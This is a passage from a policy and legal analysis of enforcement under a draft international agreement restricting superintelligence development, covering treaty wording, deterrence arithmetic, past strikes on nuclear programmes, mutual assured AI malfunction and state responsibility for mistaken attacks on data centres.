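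Outside "emergencies and time-sensitive situations," the text requires milder approaches before an attack but does not specify how many must be tried, or for how long. On a broad reading, a government could bomb the site the day after announcing a visa ban. The sentence before this requirement provides that force "should" be a last resort. The September 2025 draft also used "should" there, but it used "shall" for the requirement to try other approaches first, which suggests that the last-resort sentence was only a recommendation. The November draft replaced "shall" with the present tense, making it less clear which sentences impose duties.

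The word "measured" is hard to interpret because Article XII already requires operations to be necessary and proportionate. If it means the same thing, it is redundant. If it requires something more, an attack could be proportionate but not measured, and other parties would be free to impose sanctions on the attacker.

The first operation under Article XII would influence all these readings. If most parties accepted a strike on a half-built data centre, later attackers could cite that acceptance as practice showing agreement on what "imminently" means. A government that disagreed would need to object at once, even if it was glad the project was stopped.

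### When the permission ends

The draft is also vague about how an operation ends. The acting state can declare the threat over, but if it wants to continue, the target might need a certificate from the coalition. The draft defines the coalition as all the parties together and does not specify which of its bodies issues the certificate. If the Coalition Technical Body issues it, the United States or China could veto the certificate to prolong its own operation, which would be a version of the reverse veto.

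The article also contains two different tests for ending an operation. One paragraph ends it when the coalition verifies that the threat no longer exists, and another when the coalition certifies that the relevant activities have ceased. A developer that stopped training but kept its chips would pass the second test but might fail the first. Passing one test should be enough, because the second paragraph lists events that each require the operation to stop "without delay", but an attacker could argue otherwise.

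If Anyone Builds It names two different bodies on its separate page for Article XII of the September 2025 draft. An "AIAI" verifies that the threat is over, while the "ISIA", the agency the treaty creates, certifies that the activities have ceased. The annotated version on the If Anyone Builds It site has "ISIA" in both places, so "AIAI" is almost certainly a typing error. States can correct such errors under Article 79 of the Vienna Convention, but it would be better to find them before a decision on whether to stop a bombing campaign depends on the wording.

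Article XII sets no expiry date for a Protective Action, although the drafters set one elsewhere. When the head of the technical body makes an urgent change to a training limit, the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

### What precision costs

A more precise version of the sentence that authorises Protective Actions might read:

> If the Inspection Panel finds by clear and convincing evidence that a training run at a named site has passed or will pass 10²⁴ FLOP, and the operator has refused inspection for 48 hours, the states that the Panel names may, for 30 days, disable the AI chips at that site by cyber operation or air strike. Those states shall report each operation to all parties within 24 hours.

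This removes the need to guess what a developer intends, and someone other than the attacker judges the evidence. But it also lets a violator know how much time it has. On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100 chips would complete about 69% of a 10²⁴ FLOP run during the 48 hours of refusal, and 15,000 chips would finish it.

A developer could also stop at 9×10²³ FLOP, or split the work between sites so that no single site passed the limit. If better training methods made smaller runs dangerous, the new sentence would not cover them, as the original would. The technical body could reduce this problem by using its power to change limits quickly, provided the redraft referred to the current limit instead of a fixed number. The list of targets also excludes the power supply, which might be a safer target than a building with people inside.

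The political obstacles are probably greater. The United States and China would each have to accept a panel that could approve an attack on its own territory, and negotiators would have to agree on every number. The original avoids those arguments by letting each state judge for itself.

An agreement could combine a precise clause that allows fast action with a general clause for unforeseen dangers that requires a collective decision before anyone uses it. Requiring that decision would make the general clause's vague wording less dangerous, because the attacker would not be the one interpreting it.

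### Clauses that limit a mandate

UN resolutions contain examples of most of the available limits.

| Limit | Example in a UN resolution | Article XII of the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Named trigger | Iraq's failure to leave Kuwait by 15 January 1991 (678) | Credible evidence of activities aimed at ASI |
| Named decider | Air power in Bosnia only in close coordination with the UN (836) | Any party |
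| Closed list of means | Stopping oil tankers bound for Beira, by force if necessary (221) | An open list, introduced by "such as" |
| Geographic limit | Libya, with no occupation force (1973) | None |
| Expiry date | Two months for the French-led force in Rwanda (929) | None |
| Reporting duty | Immediate notice to the Secretary-General of measures in Libya (1973) | A public statement, which security concerns can delay |

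Some of these limits can fail badly. In Bosnia, the requirement for coordination became a "dual key", under which both the UN and NATO had to approve air strikes. Critics blamed this arrangement for the slow and limited air support when Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica in July 1995. An AI agreement that required a second body's approval would need a deadline for that body's answer and a rule for what happened if it did not reply.

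If a mandate has an expiry date, supporters of the operation must make their case again to extend it. French troops left Rwanda on schedule in August 1994. A mandate can instead end when a condition is met. The Security Council's 1994 mandate for Haiti was to last until the country was secure and stable, and Mexico objected to the lack of a time frame. The arrangement worked because the Council itself decided in January 1995 that the condition had been met. For Libya, the Council set neither a date nor a condition, and ended the authorisation by a new resolution in October 2011, a week after Gaddafi's death.

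Open-ended powers tend to outlast their purpose. Lobel and Ratner cite the national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 during the Korean War. It lasted more than 25 years, and later administrations used it for matters unrelated to Korea. They also argue that a permanent ceasefire should automatically end an authorisation to use force. For AI, the equivalent could be the verified removal of the chips, with a new decision required if the project started again.

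Security Council Report found that in UN peacekeeping, the plan of operations and the rules of engagement usually have more influence than the mandate's wording on whether troops use force. An AI agreement could therefore require states to submit model rules of engagement for review when they join, while no particular data centre is under suspicion.

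## Whether enforcement would deter, and what past strikes achieved

A mandate for force can prevent violations without anyone using it, as long as governments expect cheating to leave them worse off. That expectation depends partly on how likely others are to act and partly on what an attack would achieve. There is a simple model of the first, and the best evidence on the second comes from attacks on nuclear programmes.

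### A small model of deterrence

Let *p* be the chance that others detect a violation, *q* the chance that they then enforce the agreement, *L* the loss that enforcement imposes and *G* the gain from violating. A government that compares average costs and gains will comply if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*.

If *p* = 0.8, *L* = 50 and *G* = 10, with *L* and *G* in the same units, *q* must exceed 10 ÷ (0.8 × 50) = 0.25. A threat that enforcers would carry out one time in three would be enough.

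Here the violator keeps its gain even if others punish it. An attack that destroys the project in time also takes away the gain, so the condition becomes *pq*(*L* + *G*) > *G*, which is easier to meet. The table keeps *p* at 0.8 and *L* at 50.

| Gain from violating | *q* needed if the violator keeps the gain | *q* needed if enforcement stops the project in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
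| 30 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 100 | No value is enough | 0.83 |

The last row could describe a government that expects ASI to give it a decisive and lasting advantage over its rivals. A later penalty of this size would not deter it. It would comply only if it thought others had more than a two-in-three chance (0.8 × 0.83) of detecting the project and stopping it before it succeeded.

A government that thinks ASI might be fatal calculates differently. Suppose it values success at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the project is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so the government still has reason to proceed. At 10% the project is worth −10, and the government has reason to stop even if nobody threatens it. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that evidence about the danger could sometimes deter a government more than a mandate for force would.

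Deterrence also depends on sparing states that comply. Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, any party may attack. If five states are capable of it and each has an independent 10% chance of acting against a real violation, *q* is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, which is above 0.25. But if each also has a 3% chance of attacking a lawful project by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%, and a compliant government already expects to lose about 7. Violating raises its expected loss to about 16. That increase of 9 is less than the gain of 10, so the threat no longer deters.

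Real governments would not decide independently. Each might wait for another to take the risk, which would lower *q*, or they might all believe the same faulty intelligence.

### When an enforcer would carry out the threat

An enforcer acts only if the harm it expects to avert exceeds the harm it expects from retaliation. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that a project will cause a disaster of size 1,000, and thinks an attack would halve that chance. The attack would avert an expected harm of 50. If the target can do little in return, and the expected harm from retaliation is 5, the enforcer attacks. If the target has nuclear weapons and there is a 10% chance of a war that also does 1,000 in harm, the expected harm from retaliation is 100, and the enforcer holds back. A nuclear-armed target can make the same calculation, so it has little reason to fear the threat.

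The threat of conventional retaliation can be enough to deter an enforcer. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's Yongbyon reactor complex, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and American commanders expected a war to cause enormous casualties. The two governments negotiated a freeze instead. Any threat against the United States or China, the two states with the best chance of building ASI, would be weaker still.

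Extreme beliefs about the risk can reverse this result. If the enforcer in the example thought a disaster had a 50% chance, an attack would avert an expected harm of 250, and the enforcer would act even at a cost of 100. This makes the threat more credible, but it also makes a nuclear war over a data centre more plausible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a similar danger in a race without a treaty. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give any country a decisive advantage, but note that a rival who merely feared this might start a preventive war. Researchers disagree widely about how likely that is.

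Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They concede that promises are weak reassurance, because a government might break them once it had overwhelming power, or a successor might have different aims. A successor might also not carry out an earlier government's threats. A developer deciding whether to cheat therefore has to guess what the leaders of several countries will do when they find out, possibly years later.

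Peter Barnett of MIRI is more optimistic about enforcers' resolve. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) accepts that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, which would leave too little deterrence, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. He offers no data for this, and his argument considers how worried leaders are but not how much harm enforcement could cause. Restraint at home means giving up money and influence, whereas attacking a nuclear power might kill millions of people. A leader could sincerely accept restraint and still refuse to attack. Barnett's argument is more convincing for weaker targets, where willingness to enforce depends mostly on how worried leaders are.

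He also counts a lack of deterrence as reversible. New leaders can restore a threat their predecessors neglected, but nobody can reliably take back a dangerous model once copies have spread.

### Iraq and Syria

Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in 1981 is often regarded as the model preventive strike. The political scientist Dan Reiter disputed this in a 2005 article, "Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the 'Success' at Osiraq". He argued that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb because Iraq would have had to produce plutonium in it without international inspectors or French technicians noticing.

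Using Iraqi sources, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the attack but had no organised weapons programme. Afterwards Saddam Hussein began a secret one based on enriching uranium. The attack therefore forced Iraq onto a harder technical path but made it much more determined to get a bomb. The secret programme was badly run, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build one.

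Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion after the Osirak strike. Some of his other claims proved unreliable, so the figures may be too high. Nobody can know, either, what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. Still, any argument that the strike succeeded has to account for the programme's growth over the following decade.

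The 1991 bombing of Iraq also missed much of its secret nuclear programme. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the war began. UN inspectors later uncovered more than twenty nuclear sites. The ceasefire terms gave the inspectors access to the whole country, and they dismantled what the bombing had missed.

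Operation Desert Fox ended weapons inspectors' access to Iraq. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed the inspectors, who left just before the attack. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set back Iraq's missile programme by at least a year. The inspectors stayed out for almost four years. In that time, American intelligence agencies became confident that Iraq was rebuilding weapons it did not have.

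The best evidence for preventive strikes is probably Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007, which destroyed a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped to build at al-Kibar. Syria denied that it was a reactor, did not retaliate and is not known to have tried to build another. The circumstances were unusually favourable, because the programme depended on one building and a foreign supplier. Israel also did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. The MIRI draft would remove this advantage by requiring an attacker to publish its reasons.

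Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. In a 2010 study, they found that states were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before, if the two countries' foreign policies were far apart, or if the target was highly autocratic. Enforcers of an AI agreement might likewise be more willing to attack an old enemy than a friend that had committed the same violation. In a follow-up study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the attacks had a mixed record of delaying weapons programmes.

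Governments usually attack when they expect to succeed with consequences they can tolerate, so these cases probably make strikes look easier than they would be against an average target, let alone a great power.

### Stuxnet

Sabotage can delay a programme with less risk of war. In 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet worm destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, by outside estimates. American officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. Others doubted this, because Iran replaced the machines within months and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising. The worm also spread to about 100,000 computers, most of them unrelated to the target.

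Iran did not respond with military force or expel the inspectors, whose cameras recorded workers replacing the centrifuges. The outside world therefore still knew roughly what Iran had, which was a large advantage over Desert Fox and the later bombing of Iran.

An operation that nobody admits to does little to warn others. A developer whose training run fails may not know whether a rival sabotaged it or its own engineers made a mistake. Secret sabotage can deny a violator its gain, but it deters only if the violator suspects that more sabotage will follow.

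### What the attacks on Iran achieved

The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in late October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities. Iran apparently did not restore its main plants for at least sixteen months after the strikes.

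The strikes delayed a possible weapon by less than the damage suggests. Before them, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it chose to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, about six months longer, according to Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran's nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged*. That estimate was unchanged after two months of the 2026 war.

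It did not change, because Iran probably still has the most important material. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025. That is enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but inspectors could not go there to check.

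The inspectors had withdrawn in June 2025 for safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement to bring them back lasted from September to November. In 2026 they also lost access to most of the 13 declared facilities that the June strikes had not hit, with the nuclear power plant at Bushehr the main exception. The bombing caused only part of this loss, since Iran had already stopped the monitoring of its centrifuge workshops in February 2021.

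The IAEA has never inspected a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared at Isfahan in 2025. The agency is growing more concerned about the site, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran could also rebuild secretly at a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. The lack of visible repairs is therefore only moderately reassuring.

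The attacks also changed how Iran sees inspections. In November 2026 a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access until the war was over for good, and suggested that the real purpose of a visit would be to measure how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). Iran had its own reasons to keep inspectors out, but a government will be reluctant to answer inspectors' questions if it expects the answers to help someone choose targets. An AI agreement that relied on both inspections and air strikes would face the same difficulty.

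The second war shows how an attack can escalate. It began with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran attacked Israel and several Arab states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the price of oil rose above $126 a barrel, according to the Eurasia Review opinion article *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?*. One Iranian strike hit Dimona, the Israeli town with a nuclear facility, and Iranian state television called it retaliation for an attack on Natanz (The Express Tribune's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*). In May a drone damaged electrical equipment at a nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant then needed emergency diesel generators, according to the IAEA (2026).

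The fighting also did not produce a settlement. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not last, and the United States resumed its strikes after accusing Iran of breaking the terms on the Strait of Hormuz (Infobae, *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas*, 2026). In July American intelligence analysts thought that more strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position*, 2026). By September they thought Iran was determined to continue the war and was considering a major escalation (Ynet, *US intelligence*, 2026).

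Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and its enemies had far stronger air forces. An attacker would be in a much worse position against Chinese or American data centres, and would also have to expect retaliation against its own data centres and the power stations that supply them.

### How far chips resemble centrifuges

AI chips and centrifuges are both scarce, specialised machines, and a large project needs thousands of them in buildings with a large power supply. Chips are the better target in one respect, because they are harder to replace. Iran makes its own centrifuges, but very few countries can make advanced AI chips. If a strike destroyed a violator's chips while an effective export ban was in place, the violator might wait years for replacements.

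Software is a much worse target than enriched uranium, which is heavy, slow to produce and impossible to copy. The weights of a trained AI model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are a computer file. For the leading openly available models, that file is about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but as Barnett points out, a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. Developers also save copies throughout training, so an attack on the data centre might erase only the work done since the last copy stored elsewhere.

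An attack would therefore have to come before training finished. Bombing an enrichment plant late still stops it from producing more uranium, but bombing a data centre after the model has been moved elsewhere may achieve almost nothing. Inspectors who returned to Iran could at least weigh the uranium they found. Barnett calls verifying that model weights have been deleted an unsolved problem, so after a strike on an ASI project nobody could prove that no copies remained.

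Better training methods would also shorten any delay. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a strike destroyed 90% of a project's chips, the remaining tenth could do the original job in the original time once training became ten times more efficient. That would take about 2.1 years at the slow rate and under seven months at the fast one. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. If the research restrictions failed, enforcers would have to attack repeatedly, against smaller and smaller targets.

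### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects whether or not a treaty lets them. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. No great power could let a rival build superintelligence, they say, because the power would be in danger whether its rival kept control of the system or lost it. In their view, each would therefore disable the other's project before it succeeded, and neither would start one because both would expect this.

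Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider MAIM the default situation because large data centres are hard to protect from spies or missiles. In their view, states need only recognise it. They describe escalating responses, from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities, though they think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. To prevent accidents, they want rivals to agree on what each step means, build data centres away from cities, and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

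The comparison with nuclear weapons has a weak point, because under MAIM a state has to strike first, on its own judgement of how far a research project has progressed, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the analogy soon after the paper appeared. Later in 2025, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that states might be unable to observe the progress that mattered and so might miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. In the model, *p* could be low while the chance of a mistaken attack was high.

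Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need perfect surveillance, and that states will have to rely on deterrence because they "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about surveillance is fair, since a 50% chance of detection may deter a cautious government, but it does less to address the worry about false alarms.

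*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers, sets out what a regime based on the threat of sabotage would require. States would need clear red lines that others could monitor, the ability to do lasting damage and the willingness to do it. AI companies' security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to observe the companies' work and interfere with it. Keeping security within that narrow range for years would be difficult, especially as companies have strong commercial reasons to improve it.

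*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports MAIM as an alternative to an arms race, because mutual deterrence slows both sides. But it warns that if developers learned to block covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better defences would then make war more likely, unless the rivals had already agreed on something else.

Barnett notes that AI companies are openly racing to automate AI research, the route to superintelligence that *Superintelligence Strategy* expects rivals to sabotage. If MAIM already deterred them, the companies or their governments would presumably be more hesitant. MAIM may start to work once governments take the prospect more seriously, but for now it is a prediction about how governments will behave.

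### What a treaty would change

A treaty could improve most of the terms in the model. Chip tracking and inspections would raise the chance of detection. Written limits would make it clearer which projects were at risk, whereas under MAIM a project is at risk whenever any rival finds it unacceptable. An enforcer would have less to fear if the parties kept their promise not to retaliate for lawful enforcement. Because the limits would also bind the enforcers, a government would gain less from cheating than it would in a race it expected to lose.

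The MIRI draft secures only some of these benefits. Because Article XII lets a single state judge the evidence and attack, the draft is fairly close to MAIM with published rules. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and they suggest joint off-switches. The two proposals therefore overlap a good deal, and differ mainly over whether states should stop ASI by a common rule or each decide when a rival has gone too far.

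An agreement can do little to prevent retaliation by a nuclear power that believes its survival is at stake. If China cheated, the United States would weigh the risk of war before responding, whatever both had signed. An agreement between the two countries would therefore have to rely mostly on early detection and on each government's own fear of ASI.

The threat would be more useful against third countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up with them within a couple of years. They expect that the two powers could bring most such countries into the agreement, or suppress their projects if necessary. Against a country with few chips and no nuclear weapons, the chance of enforcement could easily exceed the 25% in the first example. Governments in that position would see that the mandate was in practice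 a threat against them, and some might be less willing to sign as a result.

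## Legal limits on enforcers and who answers for harm

A state that bombs a data centre must obey the law of armed conflict, whether or not it had a right to attack. This law governs how states fight, and it binds an aggressor and its victim equally. It would apply from the first strike made without the target state's consent, even if the attacker called the strike a Protective Action.

The main rules on targets are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 52 allows attacks only on military objectives (the rule of distinction). Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). Article 57 requires precautions, such as checking the target, choosing weapons that spare civilians and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. China has joined the Protocol and the United States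 has not, but customary law binds both to much the same rules.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged a third in Bahrain, perhaps by accident. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of an armed force deliberately targeting commercial data centres. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery services. American and Israeli forces reportedly struck at least two data centres in Tehran, according to SMEX, a digital rights group.

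A building is a military objective only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies these tests to computing. A site that processes an army's intelligence or runs its targeting software would pass. A site that only stores park rangers' personnel records would not, nor would one that once trained a military model but no longer serves the army. No public evidence shows whether any army was using the Amazon sites. Iranian state television claimed that the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks.

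These tests are a serious problem for Article XII of the MIRI draft. A company that trains a powerful model for commercial customers contributes nothing to military action, however dangerous the model may be. A site's "purpose" includes its intended future use, so a government's firm plan to use ASI for conquest might make the site a lawful target. But Just Security requires near certainty about future military use, and a company that might lose control of its model has no such plan. The United States also counts industries that sustain a war effort, but that still requires a war effort to exist.

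It would be circular for an attacker to argue that destroying the ASI project is a military advantage because the conflict is about the project. That reasoning would let a state turn any civilian building into a military objective by going to war over it. Article XII therefore appears to permit attacks on buildings that the law of armed conflict protects. The parties cannot waive that protection for a non-party. They probably cannot waive it among themselves either, because the International Law Commission's 2022 list of peremptory norms includes the basic rules of this law.

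Many data centres have both civilian and military customers. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) notes that one site may serve a country's hospitals and run its army's targeting algorithms. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) points out that the law has no category for such "dual-use" buildings, so each is either a civilian object or a military objective. The legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant view, military use of part of a site can make the whole building a military objective. SMEX holds that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, which is a reasonable proposal for new law but does not describe the present rules.

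| Data centre | Lawful target? |
|---|---|
| A company's training site with no military role | No, even if the training run breaks an AI agreement |
| A site that runs an army's targeting software | Yes, while the use continues or is firmly planned |
| A site that serves hospitals, banks and an army | Yes in principle, subject to proportionality and precautions |
| A site that serves hospitals and banks, and that an army might be using | No, as long as there is real doubt |

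### How much harm to civilians is too much

Lawyers disagree about what harm an attacker must count when it bombs a shared site. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so damage to the civilian servers inside does not count. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that damage does count. On either view, the attacker must count people killed or hurt inside and nearby, and foreseeable deaths elsewhere, such as patients dying when their hospital loses its computer systems. It does not have to count customers losing access to their bank accounts for a day. These effects are hard to foresee because outsiders can seldom find out which services run at a particular site.

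If an army keeps its data at several sites, destroying one of them brings only a small military advantage and so justifies less harm to civilians, according to Just Security. The same reasoning would apply to an ASI project whose developer had already copied the model elsewhere, so a later attack could justify fewer civilian deaths than an earlier one.

The duty to take precautions might rule out a missile strike. In the Red Cross's view, an attacker that could disable the servers with a cyber operation would have to do that instead of destroying the building. Article 57 also requires an effective warning when an attack may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". An enforcer would probably rely on that exception, because a developer with an hour's warning could move its model out along with its staff.

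Paragraph 4 of Article XII sets a weaker standard for attackers than Article 57. Article 57 requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions, while paragraph 4 requires it to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". "Practical" and "feasible" mean nearly the same thing, and military needs are relevant to both. Paragraph 4 is weaker because "subject to mission requirements" lets the mission override the duty. A commander who could halve the deaths by waiting until night might claim that the mission required an attack at noon.

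The draft requires the harm from Protective Actions to be proportionate to the aim of preventing ASI. If ASI could kill everyone, almost any number of deaths would meet that test. The law of armed conflict is much stricter because it weighs civilian harm against the "concrete and direct" advantage expected from the particular attack. A treaty could easily correct this by requiring every operation to comply with the law of armed conflict and deleting the words about mission requirements.

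Governments also have a duty to protect their own civilians by keeping military computing separate from civilian services where feasible. South Korea has a separate defence data centre, and Amazon makes self-contained modules for the American military. The MIRI draft would move most AI chips into monitored facilities, so its technical body could also check that hospitals do not depend on the sites most likely to be attacked.

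### Whose act it is

When a state's own air force drops a bomb, the act is attributable to that state, but the state may argue that it was acting for the organisation that authorised the operation. The International Law Commission's 2011 Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations address this issue, but they are not a treaty, and some of them rest on very little practice. They would apply to the MIRI coalition only if it had a legal personality separate from its members, which is uncertain because the draft defines the coalition simply as all the parties together.

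Article 7 covers troops whom a state lends to an organisation. Their conduct counts as the organisation's if the organisation has "effective control" over it. This depends on who actually gave the orders, whatever flag the troops carried. For example, in Somalia in 1993, several national contingents asked their own capitals for instructions before they obeyed the UN commander, so the UN could hardly be held responsible for everything they did. Troops that the Security Council authorises but does not command remain the responsibility of their own governments. The UN took this position on the French-led operation in Rwanda in 1994.

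The European Court of Human Rights used a looser test in *Behrami and Saramati* (2007). In Kosovo in 2000, a group of boys found unexploded bomblets from NATO's air campaign. One boy died and his brother was badly injured, and their family blamed French troops for failing to clear the site. Ruzhdi Saramati complained separately that the NATO-led force had detained him unlawfully. The Court held that the Security Council kept "ultimate authority and control" over the operation, so it treated the conduct as the UN's. Both cases failed because the UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The United Nations commentary objects that having ultimate control hardly implies a role in the act itself, and the Secretary-General later accepted responsibility only to the extent of the UN's operational control.

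In *Al-Jedda* (2011), the same court reached the opposite result for Iraq. British troops had held Hilal Al-Jedda in Basra for more than three years without charge, and Britain argued that the UN was responsible for his detention because the Security Council had authorised the multinational force. The Court found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops, and it ordered Britain to pay him €25,000.

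The Dutch courts went further by holding a state responsible for troops who were formally under UN command. Dutch peacekeepers were at Srebrenica in July 1995 when Bosnian Serb forces captured the town and killed about 8,000 men and boys. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three men whom the peacekeepers had sent out of their compound. The Dutch government had effective control because it had shared in the decisions about the evacuation, and the court accepted that one act could be attributed to both a state and the UN. In 2019 the court found the state partly liable for the deaths of about 350 other men. It estimated that they would have had a 10% chance of survival if they had been allowed to stay, so it limited the damages to 10% of the relatives' losses.

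Two further articles deal with attempts to avoid responsibility. Under Article 17, an organisation is responsible if it gets around one of its own obligations by authorising members to do what it could not lawfully do itself, and a member acts because of that authorisation. Under Article 61, a state is responsible if it gets around one of its obligations by causing an organisation to act for it. Both articles require an intention to avoid the obligation, which is hard to prove. Membership alone does not make a state responsible for what an organisation does.

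### An attack on the wrong site

Suppose the Executive Council finds that a party has hidden chips in a country that hasn't joined the agreement, and recommends Protective Actions. Another party bombs a warehouse in that country. The bombing kills 20 people, and the building turns out to have been an ordinary commercial data centre.

The attack would be attributed to the attacking state under all of these tests. The state's own officers chose the target and gave the orders, so it had effective control. Even the looser test from *Behrami* would not shift responsibility to the Council, because the Council can neither order nor forbid an operation.

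The coalition's responsibility would depend partly on who made the mistake. If the Council named the right building and the pilots hit another, only the attacker made a mistake. If the Council named the wrong building, Article 17 might apply. The United Nations commentary says that an authorisation need not be called one, so a recommendation that members were expected to follow could count as one. But the Commission removed recommendations from an earlier version of the article, which is a strong argument against interpreting it to cover them. The coalition could also argue that the attacker did not act because of the recommendation, since Article XII already allowed it to attack.

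Under Article 61, the victims' government could try to hold the United States and China responsible for approving the recommendation. It would have to show that the two governments used the Council to get around the ban on force. The claim would probably fail if the two governments honestly believed the intelligence.

The attacking state would owe full reparation for an unlawful attack, even if its mistake was honest. Collecting the money is another matter.

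| Defendant | Where | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking state | International Court of Justice | The state must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction |
| Attacking state | Courts of the bombed country | State immunity for military acts |
| Attacking state | Its own courts | Laws and doctrines that exclude claims over military operations |
| The coalition | National courts | Possible immunity, and few assets to seize |
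| United States and China, as Council members | International Court of Justice | Neither accepts its general jurisdiction |
| Commanders | International Criminal Court | An honest mistake about the target is usually a defence |

Only governments can bring cases to the International Court of Justice, so the families would depend on their own government to sue. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members over the 1999 bombing, but the Court lacked jurisdiction and never decided whether the bombing was lawful. Even a successful case can take decades. In 2005 the Court ruled against Uganda over its operations in Congo, but it didn't set the compensation of $325 million until 2022.

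If the attacker were European, the families could try bringing a claim before the European Court of Human Rights. In 2001 the court rejected a claim over NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, ruling that the victims were not within the attackers' jurisdiction. It has since become more willing to examine attacks abroad. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for military attacks in Ukraine and for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17.

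Lawsuits in the attacker's own courts have usually failed. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The Clinton administration said the factory was linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden, relying largely on a soil sample and other secret intelligence. Many experts came to doubt this. The owner sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that judges could not second-guess the president's decision to attack and dismissed the case. The owner received no compensation. China's law on suits against the government similarly excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.

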